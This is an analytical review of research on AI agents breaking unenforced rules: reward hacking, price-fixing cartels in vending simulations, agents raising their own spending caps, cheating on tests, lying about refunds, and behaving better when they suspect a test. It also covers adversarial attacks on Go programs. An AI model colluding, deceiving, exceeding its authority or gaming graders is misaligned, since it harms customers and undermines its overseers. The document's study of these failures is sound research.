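Many agents break unenforced rules, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that they shouldn't. The rate varies greatly between models, so training by reward doesn't inevitably lead to rule-breaking. But an environment that enforces all its rules gives an agent no practice at following a rule for any reason other than enforcement.

### Three ways to put a rule in an environment

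In the chair-buying episode, any order above $50,000 needs a manager's approval. A designer could build this rule in three ways. The order tool could reject any such order that lacks an approval number. The tool could accept the order, and the grader could give the agent a reward of 0. Or the rule could appear only in the purchasing manual, with nothing to stop or penalize a breach. Some unenforced rules, such as the law against bribery, aren't written down because any competent buyer should know them. τ-bench contains rules of all three kinds. Its rule that an agent must get the customer's explicit yes before making a change is unenforced.

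If the software blocks every breach, training never compares an attempt that follows the rule with one that breaks it. The agent also loses very little by trying to break it. The agent in the episode asked for approval only after the order tool returned an error, and it still earned full reward. It had practiced getting a missing approval number, but a real manager might have refused to approve the order.

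Penalizing breaches discourages them. But when the grader catches every breach, an agent that follows the rule earns the same reward as one that only avoids what the grader penalizes. If the grader misses some breaches, the second agent can earn more.

Training can teach an agent to break a rule that is stated in the manual but not enforced, even if nobody meant to reward breaking it. Suppose the agent asks for approval in 8 of 16 attempts and, in the other 8, splits the purchase into two orders of $28,500, each below the approval threshold. Asking takes extra turns, so 6 of the attempts with a request finish in time, compared with 7 of those with split orders. GRPO gives each success an advantage of about +0.48 and each failure about −2.08. The advantages add up to about +1.3 for splitting and −1.3 for asking, so the update makes splitting more common.

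Training on enforced rules could also have the opposite effect. If the rules differ from task to task and the prompt lists them, the simplest way to earn reward may be to read the rules and follow them. An agent with that habit might follow an unenforced rule too. Reward alone doesn't determine which lesson an agent learns, so experiments are needed to find out.

### A supervisor who is sometimes away

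Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran one such experiment with text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. In one puzzle, Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The agent can see whether a supervisor is present, and loses points for crossing only if one is. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with GRPO on this observed reward. They also kept a hidden score for whether the agent behaved safely, supervised or not.

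Before training, four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between the observed reward and the hidden score, but training produced one. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10 in two of its three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, respectively. Finer-grained credit for individual steps, a longer memory of past moves and a bonus for varied behavior did not fix the problem, and a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed it.

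The models could barely do the puzzle before training, and the larger ones' hidden scores rose as they learned to reach the goal, so they did not start out following the rule and then stop. Punishment was also their only source of information about the rule, because the prompt described only the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves. The experiment therefore shows what models learn from reward alone, not whether agents disobey rules they have read. Four more capable models that had no training on the puzzle, including GPT-5-mini, took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they had probably not noticed the rule.

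Stating the aim helped in another puzzle, Boat Race, where an agent is meant to complete laps but can collect points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45.

### Laws that nobody mentioned

In the first of two Project Vend episodes involving laws from outside the shop, an engineer asked Claudius about a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, the manager agent, called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the January price. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which Anthropic says bans such contracts. Seymour canceled the plan and apologized.

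In the second episode, Claudius offered a security job at $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum. Claudius backed off, replying that the job would need the chief executive's approval anyway.

The model had probably read about both laws in training, but it didn't connect them with these deals. Both agents gave up their plans as soon as someone objected, even though nobody threatened a penalty. That looks more like a failure to recall the law than a willingness to break it. Their response is weaker evidence that they cared about the law's purpose, since Claudius's reply was about who had to approve the job, not whether the wage was fair.

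Sanitized environments give agents little practice at working out which rules apply. If the prompt or the software contains every rule that affects the reward, an agent never needs to look for others that might apply.

### Price-fixing and the risk of being reported

Agents in Vending-Bench Arena have fixed prices knowing that they were colluding. Price-fixing is an agreement between competitors not to undercut each other, and US law forbids it. The simulation lets agents email one another about prices and report one another for unfair behavior. But according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), the simulated management in a July 2026 round answered every report by saying it might or might not act, and never acted.

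In an early case, Claude Opus 4.6 helped push the price of bottled water up to $3 and praised its own "pricing coordination", as Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Its successor, Opus 4.8, colluded less often. In an excerpt from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it considered whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for". It decided that the simulation's rules did not forbid coordinating prices, accepted the deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. On another occasion, it turned down a deal as risky and "probably against the rules".

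Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8 behaved well because it feared the consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that it stayed honest because ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion.

Andon Labs reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an offense, not on how much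 harm it would do.

The agents were told to maximize profit and might have read that as permission, which may explain part of this behavior. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in the same arena games. Results also change quickly between versions. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 took part in a cartel or suggested one in every arena game it played, six in total. Opus 5.5 thought about colluding roughly thirty times but always decided against it.

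### Avoiding punishment or accepting the purpose

An agent that only wants to avoid punishment will break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty:

g > q × L

Here g is the gain, q is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss if caught. If a cartel would bring in an extra $500 and the fine is $2,000, this agent colludes whenever it thinks the chance of getting caught is below 25%. An agent that accepts the rule's purpose of stopping sellers from overcharging customers refuses to collude even when that chance is zero. Training that punishes every breach severely enough makes the two agents behave identically.

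They also differ where a rule has a loophole. Splitting a $57,000 purchase into two orders of $28,500 complies with the wording of a $50,000 approval threshold. An agent that understands that the threshold exists so that a manager sees large purchases would ask for approval anyway. An agent that obeys rules simply because they are rules would behave well when nobody was watching, but might still split the order.

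Excerpts from an agent's reasoning are only moderate evidence of which type it is, because the written reasons may not have driven its choice. A better test would vary only the chance of getting caught.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes fairly close to testing a rule that is stated but not enforced. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. One had no rule against cheating, another told the model to solve the task legitimately, and the harshest listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no rule to 8.5% with the harshest prompt, but four models cheated more when told not to. The harshest prompt also made the rule clearer, so the threat of failure may not explain the drop.

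Some agents may think they are following the rules when they are not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their own attempts to cheat in its tests. The models called the behavior wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Clearer instructions would help such an agent more than harsher penalties.

Agents also seem to take cues from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". That label should have deterred an agent that cared only about avoiding penalties, so fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation. The agents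 may have taken the cheat as a sign of what teammates normally do, or as a useful method.

### How much models differ

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

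| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Developers can evidently build capable agents that seldom cheat. Cheating rates differ greatly even among Google's own models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI as similarly concluding from its own tests that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on its capability.

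A low rate doesn't show why an agent behaves well. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them directly, but they may have penalized similar cheats in training. An agent that learned only to avoid those cheats could still break an unfamiliar kind of rule. An agent might also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested.

### A spending cap that agents could lift

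*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested a spending rule with real money. Agents received a digital wallet containing about $10, with a spending cap of one cent a day. They had to pay three one-cent invoices, so they couldn't finish that day without raising the cap. Raising it required the owner's approval, but the agents had enough access to the owner's accounts to approve it themselves. Neither the task nor any attacker suggested doing so.

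Nine of the ten models raised their own cap in at least one of 20 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. It paid what the cap allowed and reported the remaining invoices to the user. With only 20 runs, its true rate of raising the cap could still be as high as about 14%. Rates varied widely across models, and more capable models did not clearly raise the cap less often.

The chair-buying agent practiced similar behavior when it treated an error message as a request for an approval number. Software appeared to enforce the wallet's cap, but the agents could lift it, so they could choose whether to obey it. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If every message between the owner and the payment service passes through a computer the agent controls, no system can accept all genuine approvals and reject all forged ones.

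In another version of the test, an attacker's email urged the agents to raise the owner's cap. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised it less often than they had without the email, because they recognized a likely attack and deferred to the user. Training an agent to resist attackers may therefore do little to improve its behavior when no attacker is present.

Agents can keep to a budget in other circumstances. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon made no budget errors, and each failed only one of the benchmark's 80 payment tasks. That benchmark counted overspending as a mistake, whereas in the wallet experiment the agent had to exceed the cap to finish the task.

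### Do agents break rules because nobody is harmed?

Simulations may exaggerate how badly agents would behave elsewhere. A cartel in Vending-Bench overcharges no real customers, and bluffing in a card game doesn't make a person dishonest in ordinary life. Fable 5 reasoned this way when it considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

The wallet experiment used real money and a real payment service, but it only partly answers the question. The sums were tiny, and the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices, so an agent could reasonably have thought the user wouldn't mind.

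*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more serious misconduct in AISI's tests, where models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations". Although the targets were real, the models may have believed they were simulated, so the attacks don't show that the models would knowingly harm real people.

Users also report misconduct by agents in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports, of which 622 involve destructive actions and 237 involve unauthorized access. About 41% of the incidents caused no real damage, and 3.4% were severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the total number of tasks is unknown, so they can't show how common the problem is.

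An agent can also behave better when it believes it is in a simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what punishments the designers might have programmed, and Andon Labs found that this could lead it to decline a deal. Simulations may therefore understate misconduct as well as overstate it. Even if an agent breaks rules only when it thinks nobody involved is real, its good conduct depends on judging correctly what is real, which is risky because agents often accept false information from their tools.

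## Can better training environments teach these skills?

Better environments can teach agents to guard a client's secrets, hold out for a good price and recover from faulty tools. Some of this carries over to situations that weren't in the training. But no design tested so far has produced an agent that a new opponent can't learn to beat. Designers can make the simulated workplace more realistic, vary its conditions, add a hostile counterparty with a fixed strategy, or add opponents that learn.

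### Four channels between simulation and use

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a scheme from robotics, where engineers have long trained machines in simulators that only approximate the physical world. They define the gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score in use, and trace it to four channels:

- observation, or what the agent sees, such as a vendor's listing
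- action, or what the agent can do, such as the tools it can choose from
- transition, or what follows an action, such as whether a paid order arrives
- reward, or what counts as success, such as whether the score includes fees and delays

The chair-buying episode is tidy in all four respects: its listings are accurate, its four tools do different jobs, every valid order goes through, and the grader checks only the final database.

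Most of Liu and colleagues' examples are faults rather than tricks. In one, Qwen3-Next-80B's error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5% when users wrote in Chinese instead of English. Models in this test often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in the tool's fields in the user's language when the software expected English.

The scheme fits swindlers less well because they can attack through any channel, using a false listing, a look-alike payment tool or goods that never ship. They will prefer whichever channel the agent guards least, so protecting a channel against ordinary faults may do little against someone looking for a way through it.

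### A more realistic workplace

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated computer parts seller that their company, Surge AI, built. The simulation has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, some incomplete or with conflicting dates. Its order search returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. When GPT-5.2 was asked for every November order of one product, it received ten, going back only to November 18, and reported them as the complete list.

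Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each. A language model graded each final answer, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. After GLM 4.6 was trained on 1,000 tasks, the proportion of 150 other tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

The model also improved on tests built by other groups. Its score on the retail part of τ²-Bench rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications, its score rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and it solved 19 tasks on all three tries, up from 10. It took more turns per Toolathlon task, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration and checking.

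This is good evidence that office skills transfer to unfamiliar software, but weaker evidence that realism was the cause, because Mehta and colleagues did not train the same model in a less realistic version of the environment. Wang and colleagues' machine-written environments, which are not lifelike, also raised scores on an outside test of tool use. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result.

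Corecraft partly fixes the observation channel, because its records can mislead, and the reward channel, because its criteria cover more than a final database. None of the reported tests includes a party who tries to cheat the agent. Learning to ask for the next page of results teaches an agent that records can be incomplete, but not to suspect that someone falsified them.

### Varied conditions

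Robotics engineers often vary a simulator's friction, lighting and other settings at random, so that the real world resembles one more variation. They call this domain randomization. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to tool use, with 22 kinds of disturbance across the four channels.

They first tested 21 models, most of them small or mid-sized. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Errors after a tool call, such as a timeout, lowered it by roughly 30 points, and misleading information about the tools lowered it by roughly 40. For example, a decoy tool might have a name ending in "Budget" but a description listing a higher cost, and models tended to go by the name. This is the closest the benchmark comes to a dishonest vendor. Larger models did not reliably do better.

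They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 tasks with disturbances in every channel except transition. Misleading tool information lowered this model's accuracy by 33.1 points, compared with 45.0 for the same model trained on clean tasks. Runtime errors lowered it by 23.1 points instead of 31.5, even though the training tasks included no such errors. Accuracy on clean tasks was about the same for both. After an error, the model trained with disturbances was less likely to give up and more likely to try another call, which seems to have been the main change.

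A further experiment shows how much of such a gain depends on training with the specific problem. On tasks with misleading tool information, the model trained on clean tasks was right 18.8% of the time. Training on other kinds of disturbance raised this to 23.0%, and training that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%. Training on other disturbances therefore produced a little over a third of the gain, which agrees with the human research on varied practice, but most of the gain came from including misleading information in training.

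Persistence could backfire with a swindler, who may say the first payment failed and ask for another. More fundamentally, training on random variation rewards average performance. An agent that copes with 999 disturbances out of 1,000 will score very well, but an opponent who discovers the remaining one can use it every time.

### Exploitability

Rock, paper, scissors shows the difference between doing well on average and being hard to beat. Let a win count as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Suppose an agent practices against an opponent who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its average score per round would be:

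always rock: 0.25 − 0.25 = 0

always paper: 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25

always scissors: 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25

Training on this opponent favors always playing paper. An opponent who notices will switch to scissors and win every round, so the agent's score drops from 0.25 in training to −1 in deployment.

A strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent who knows the strategy can gain with the best possible reply. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, and the practice opponent's own habits have an exploitability of 0.25. Choosing each move with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 0, because no reply beats it on average.

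The safe mixture also earns nothing from the practice opponent, so the reward pushes the agent away from it. The agent can compromise by playing paper a fraction w of the time and mixing equally otherwise, but it then earns only 0.25w from the practice opponent and could lose w to an opponent who adapts.

In business, unlike in this game, both sides can gain from a deal, so low exploitability is only worth having if the agent also has a good record on honest trades.

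### Practice against a fixed counterparty

A fixed counterparty can still react. For example, a language model playing a seller responds to what the buyer writes, but it doesn't learn from one negotiation to the next.

A different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way. The buyer was Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model, and the same model played the seller. They used 802 real products for training and held back 128. Each side had a private limit, and software stopped the seller from agreeing to a price below its cost. For a completed deal, the buyer's reward was:

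R = (B − P) / |B − C|

Here B is the buyer's budget, P is the final price and C is the seller's cost. If the budget is $56 and the cost is $26, a deal at $30 earns about 0.87 and a deal at $56 earns 0. Walking away also earns 0, and offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. When the cost exceeds the budget, any deal earns a negative reward, so the buyer also practices walking away.

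The untrained model made opening offers close to its budget. Early in training, it opened so low that sellers often walked away. It then learned to open somewhat higher, and finally to open low again while still closing about 90% of the possible deals.

The results below are average rewards, where 1 would mean capturing all the available savings.

| Seller in the test | Trained buyer | Same model before training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
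|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seller, new products | 0.77 | below 0.1 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.18 |
| Begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

The first row tests only new instances, since the products changed and the seller did not. The GPT-5.4 row tests a stronger opponent that the buyer had never faced. The last three rows come closest to testing new kinds of opponent, although Liu and colleagues created them by rewriting the seller's instructions. One seller pleaded for a higher price, another threatened the buyer and the third refused nearly everything. The trained buyer did best against all of them, so it had learned more than the habits of one seller.

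The buyer had learned to hold out under pressure, which Claudius failed to do in Anthropic's office shop. The study doesn't test whether the buyer can detect fraud, because the products always matched their descriptions and no seller could take the money and send nothing.

No seller had studied the buyer either. In one sample negotiation, the trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30. A seller who had seen a few such negotiations could profit by waiting for the next offer. The unyielding seller knew nothing about the buyer, but it removed most of the buyer's gains simply by being stubborn.

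Huang and colleagues also used a fixed counterparty when they trained small models to keep a client's secrets. Their training environment repaired the transition channel, because what the agent revealed affected what the counterparty did next, and the reward channel, because useful leaks lowered the score. Leakage fell from 58% to 19% for Qwen3-4B, from 37% to 6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 57% to 13% for Marin-8B. All three models also made more progress on the client's task, so they did not reduce leakage by going silent.

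Some decisions in the same training included manipulative material, such as fabricated endorsements and false urgency. This material was written in advance and did not react to the agent. Correct decisions rose from 59% to 71% for Llama and from 52% to 80% for Marin.

Those figures come from new instances of the scenarios used in training. Huang and colleagues also replaced the counterparty with Claude Haiku 4.5, which these models had not encountered. Qwen kept 86.5% of its reduction in leakage and Llama 82.5%. The counterparty's role was still familiar, so this test provides little evidence about how the models would handle unfamiliar schemes.

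PrincipalBench, a benchmark from another group, is a harder test of transfer. On it, the trained Qwen model's rate of harmful failures fell from 41.7% to 12.0%, but its leak rate fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%. The leak rate had less room to fall, but the drop is still disappointing for a method that cut leakage by two-thirds on its own test.

Training on one skill also did little for the other. A model that practiced only keeping secrets became very good at it but stayed poor at resisting manipulation, and a model that practiced only resisting manipulation showed the reverse. This suggests that adding hagglers to an environment won't make an agent good at spotting forged invoices.

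### Opponents that learn

An obvious remedy for the weaknesses left by training against a fixed opponent is to let the opponent learn too. The simplest version is self-play, in which an agent practices against copies of itself. Self-play has produced champions at Go and other games, but it can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if an agent always plays paper, its copy learns to play scissors. The agent then learns rock, and the copy learns paper. They may repeat this cycle and never learn to play all three moves equally often.

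In 2020, Gleave and colleagues showed that skills learned through self-play can be fragile. They took simulated robots trained this way, stopped their learning, and trained new opponents against them for as little as 3% of the original training time. In one game, the new opponent had to keep the other robot from getting past, and it sometimes won by falling over and curling into a ball. Training the original robot further against that opponent protected it from that opponent, but repeating the attack produced another opponent that could beat it.

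The same year, Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, which also trains the model that designs the environment. This designer builds a level, such as a maze, and two agents attempt it. The designer's reward is the second agent's score minus the first agent's, a quantity called regret. A designer rewarded only when the first agent failed would build mazes with no exit. Under PAIRED, those mazes bring no reward because the second agent fails too, so the designer has to find levels that are solvable but that the first agent can't yet solve. The same principle would suit simulated fraud. An agent can't learn from a lie that no agent could detect, since every attempt gets the same reward and every advantage is zero.

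Another approach is to train the agent against many opponents. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained agents against groups of opponents that also kept learning and differed only in their random starting points. They then froze each agent and measured how much training a new attacker needed to beat it. In Laser Tag, a simple shooting game, attackers needed on average less than 60% as much training as the self-play agents they beat. Agents trained against 20 to 80 opponents generally took longer to beat, and larger groups helped more, though the results were noisy. In a second game, training against more than two opponents made no significant difference.

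Training against n opponents for this protection takes n + 1 times as much computing as training one agent. Czempin and Gleave also point out that games with a strict winner and loser should be the easier case. In games where agents benefit from cooperating, an agent may learn to cooperate in ways that others can exploit, which is a risk for any agent that has to trade.

#### The Go programs

The most thorough test of whether adversarial practice works comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained against KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. Its moves led KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly judged to be safe. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack by hand and beat several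 superhuman programs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to add positions from the attack to the program's training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but retrained attackers still beat it. One won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

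The second defense was an arms race over nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until it reliably beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers. When it searched deeply, it still lost 42% of its games to the final attacker, which had used only about a quarter as much computing power.

An attacker with no exposure to the earlier rounds won 81% of games at a moderate search depth, using less than 5% of the defender's computing. It won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much, so the defense did make some attacks harder.

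For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The new program lost 78% of its games against a retrained attacker.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find the variations easy to handle once they understand the idea, but the programs seem to have learned a defense to each version separately. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much.

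Go programs should be easier to defend than business agents, because the rules of Go limit what an attacker can do and the programs are far better than people at the game. But a company can limit attempts and update its agent, whereas the attackers in Go could play as many games as they liked against a frozen program. A designer can also explain a scheme to a language model in words, which nobody could do for KataGo. The Go results show that beating every known attack is poor evidence that an agent can beat the next one, but given these differences, they don't show that agents will always stay exploitable.

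#### Later work

More recent research has looked for a wider variety of weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, which extends the idea of regret to opponents. It keeps a group of opponents, records the levels where the agent has the highest regret against each one, and trains the agent on those combinations. The pairing matters because the worst combination for an agent need not include the opponent or the level that is hardest on average. For example, a purchasing agent might handle a lying vendor or a rushed deadline separately but fail when it faces both at once.

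Samvelyan also used automated searches to expose weaknesses in a strong football-playing program, including mistakes over the offside rule, and to generate varied prompts that make language models misbehave. Meta used the prompt-generation method to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. Such searches could reduce the resource demands that held back the Go defenses. But neither the negotiation study nor Huang and colleagues' work trained against an opponent that learned, so it is unclear how much such opponents would help language agents.

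### How inventive is a simulated swindler?

A language model playing a swindler can only try schemes that it can think of and its instructions allow. Models are not very good even at playing honest customers. Zhou and colleagues compared simulated and human customers on τ-bench and scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled the people. The best model scored 76, while people compared with other people scored about 93. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people did no better.

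Telling a model to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5 mini's habits more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Simulated customers also tended to change the subject politely where real ones might accuse the agent. An agent trained on such customers would get little practice handling anger, and even less handling people who fake anger to get a refund.

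A model can also miss openings that it would find on another try. Huang and colleagues had their opponent examine each reply at four randomness settings, which together recovered 26 to 39% more of the client's secrets than any single setting did. Training against Qwen3.5-35B as the opponent also gave better results than training against Claude Haiku 4.5.

Opponents that learn can find tactics a model wouldn't think of unprompted, as in the attack on KataGo, but they can use only the actions the simulation includes. The KataGo attack needed only legal Go moves, but a simulated supplier that can't attach documents will never learn to send forged board minutes, however long it trains.

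### Practice that the agent recognizes as practice

Agents sometimes suspect they are in a simulation or a test, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Vending-Bench and the email assistant Fiu did during its public challenge. If an agent can tell training from real work, it may learn to be careful only during training.

The problem is in what the agent observes, because training contains signs that the setting is artificial, and the agent won't see them in use. If every training episode looks artificial, an agent that checks every invoice behaves identically to one that checks only when the setting looks artificial. Both earn the same reward, so training gives no reason to prefer the first, even though the second will stop checking in use.

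Training environments can help even if they are imperfectly realistic. In the earlier invoice example, a check costs 0.02 and catches 80% of frauds. If half the training invoices are fraudulent, the average loss per invoice is 0.50 without checking and 0.12 with it. If the second agent mistakes 10% of training episodes for real ones, it skips the check in those episodes and loses an extra 0.038 per invoice, averaged over all episodes. This difference produces a training signal that favors the agent that always checks, and the signal gets stronger as the second agent mistakes more episodes for real ones.

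Adding more fraud to an unconvincing simulation may backfire by teaching the agent to associate fraud with artificial settings. A designer can weaken that association by making fraud equally common in obviously artificial episodes and convincing ones. Hiding the grading is harder, since a grader scores every training episode but hardly any real purchases.

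## Does training agents to resist opponents also teach them to cheat?

Training an agent to resist opponents can also teach it to cheat, probably because the training rewards profit regardless of how the agent makes it. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic dropped some business training from Opus 4.8 after finding that this training had made Opus 4.7 less honest. Opus 4.8 cheated much less but lost far more money to swindlers. Later models suggest that resistance and dishonesty don't always occur together, although the evidence that one agent can be both honest and hard to cheat is still indirect.

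### The training that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the company's report on the model's tests and risks, says that Opus 4.7 received training "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 no longer misbehaved in the same ways in Vending-Bench, but it was easier to scam and got worse deals from other agents. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical.

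The passage doesn't describe the training environments or explain how Anthropic scored the agent in them and traced the dishonesty to them. Anthropic says it investigates how different environments affect a model's conduct, so it may have better evidence than a comparison of two finished models. The passage also doesn't separate business skills from resistance to adversaries. Ordinary trading practice could have taught Opus 4.7 to lie even if nobody in the environment tried to cheat it. In that case, removing the practice against adversaries gave up some protection without making the model more honest.

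### More honest and easier to cheat

Andon Labs published its own comparison on May 28, the day the system card came out. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

Opus 4.8 behaved much better. Andon Labs had caught Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, in practices such as forming price cartels, lying about having paid refunds, and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs found only price-fixing among these in Opus 4.8, and less of it. But Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war when another agent left a cartel, and it warned one group of rivals that the weakest of them would run out of money first.

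Opus 4.8 may have bargained less well than Opus 4.7 partly because it was less dishonest. Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers to push prices down, and an agent that stops doing this will tend to pay more even if it bargains just as well in every other way. Greater honesty doesn't explain Opus 4.8's losses to fraudulent wholesalers, because an agent can turn down a worthless membership without lying. Those losses are therefore better evidence that Opus 4.8 had lost some resistance than the prices it paid.

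The thirtyfold figure is also fragile, because one disastrous run could account for much of it. The benchmark's published balances are averages of five runs. If the scam figure is too, the $9,000 payment alone adds $1,800 to the average loss per run.

### How much was bad memory?

Opus 4.8's poor result surprised Andon Labs, which ran the simulation again with the model's reasoning effort set to "High" instead of "Max". The change nearly doubled its final balance. Anthropic's system card gives these figures for both models:

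| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

More reasoning helped Opus 4.7 but hurt Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs suspects that memory is the reason. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as at High. This filled its context window sooner, so the software had to compress earlier messages more than twice as often to make room. Each compression can lose details, such as which supplier took the money and sent nothing.

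The same figures can roughly separate the effects of memory and training. Opus 4.7 at Max wrote about as much reasoning as Opus 4.8 at High, so memory should have limited them to a similar degree. Opus 4.7 still finished $5,150 ahead, which is about 65% of the $7,945 gap between the two models at Max. Memory might therefore explain about a third of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The balances also reflect mistakes unrelated to being cheated. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. In Vending-Bench Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. These mistakes may have come from the removal of its business training, or Opus 4.8 may have lost track of its own notes. Either way, the fall in its balance overstates how much resistance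 to opponents it lost.

### Other differences between the models

Anthropic changed more than the business training between the two versions, and Opus 4.8 is also more honest in work unrelated to trade. According to the system card, it leaves flawed code unreported much less often than any previous Claude model. Removing the business training can't be the only reason for that improvement unless all those models had the same training. The other changes may also account for some of the better conduct in Vending-Bench.

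Opus 4.8 is also better than Opus 4.7 at recognizing tests. AISI found that it could distinguish real work from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for the older model. That might explain some of its better behavior. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to suspecting a test, the model's behavior changed only modestly, so test recognition is probably a minor factor.

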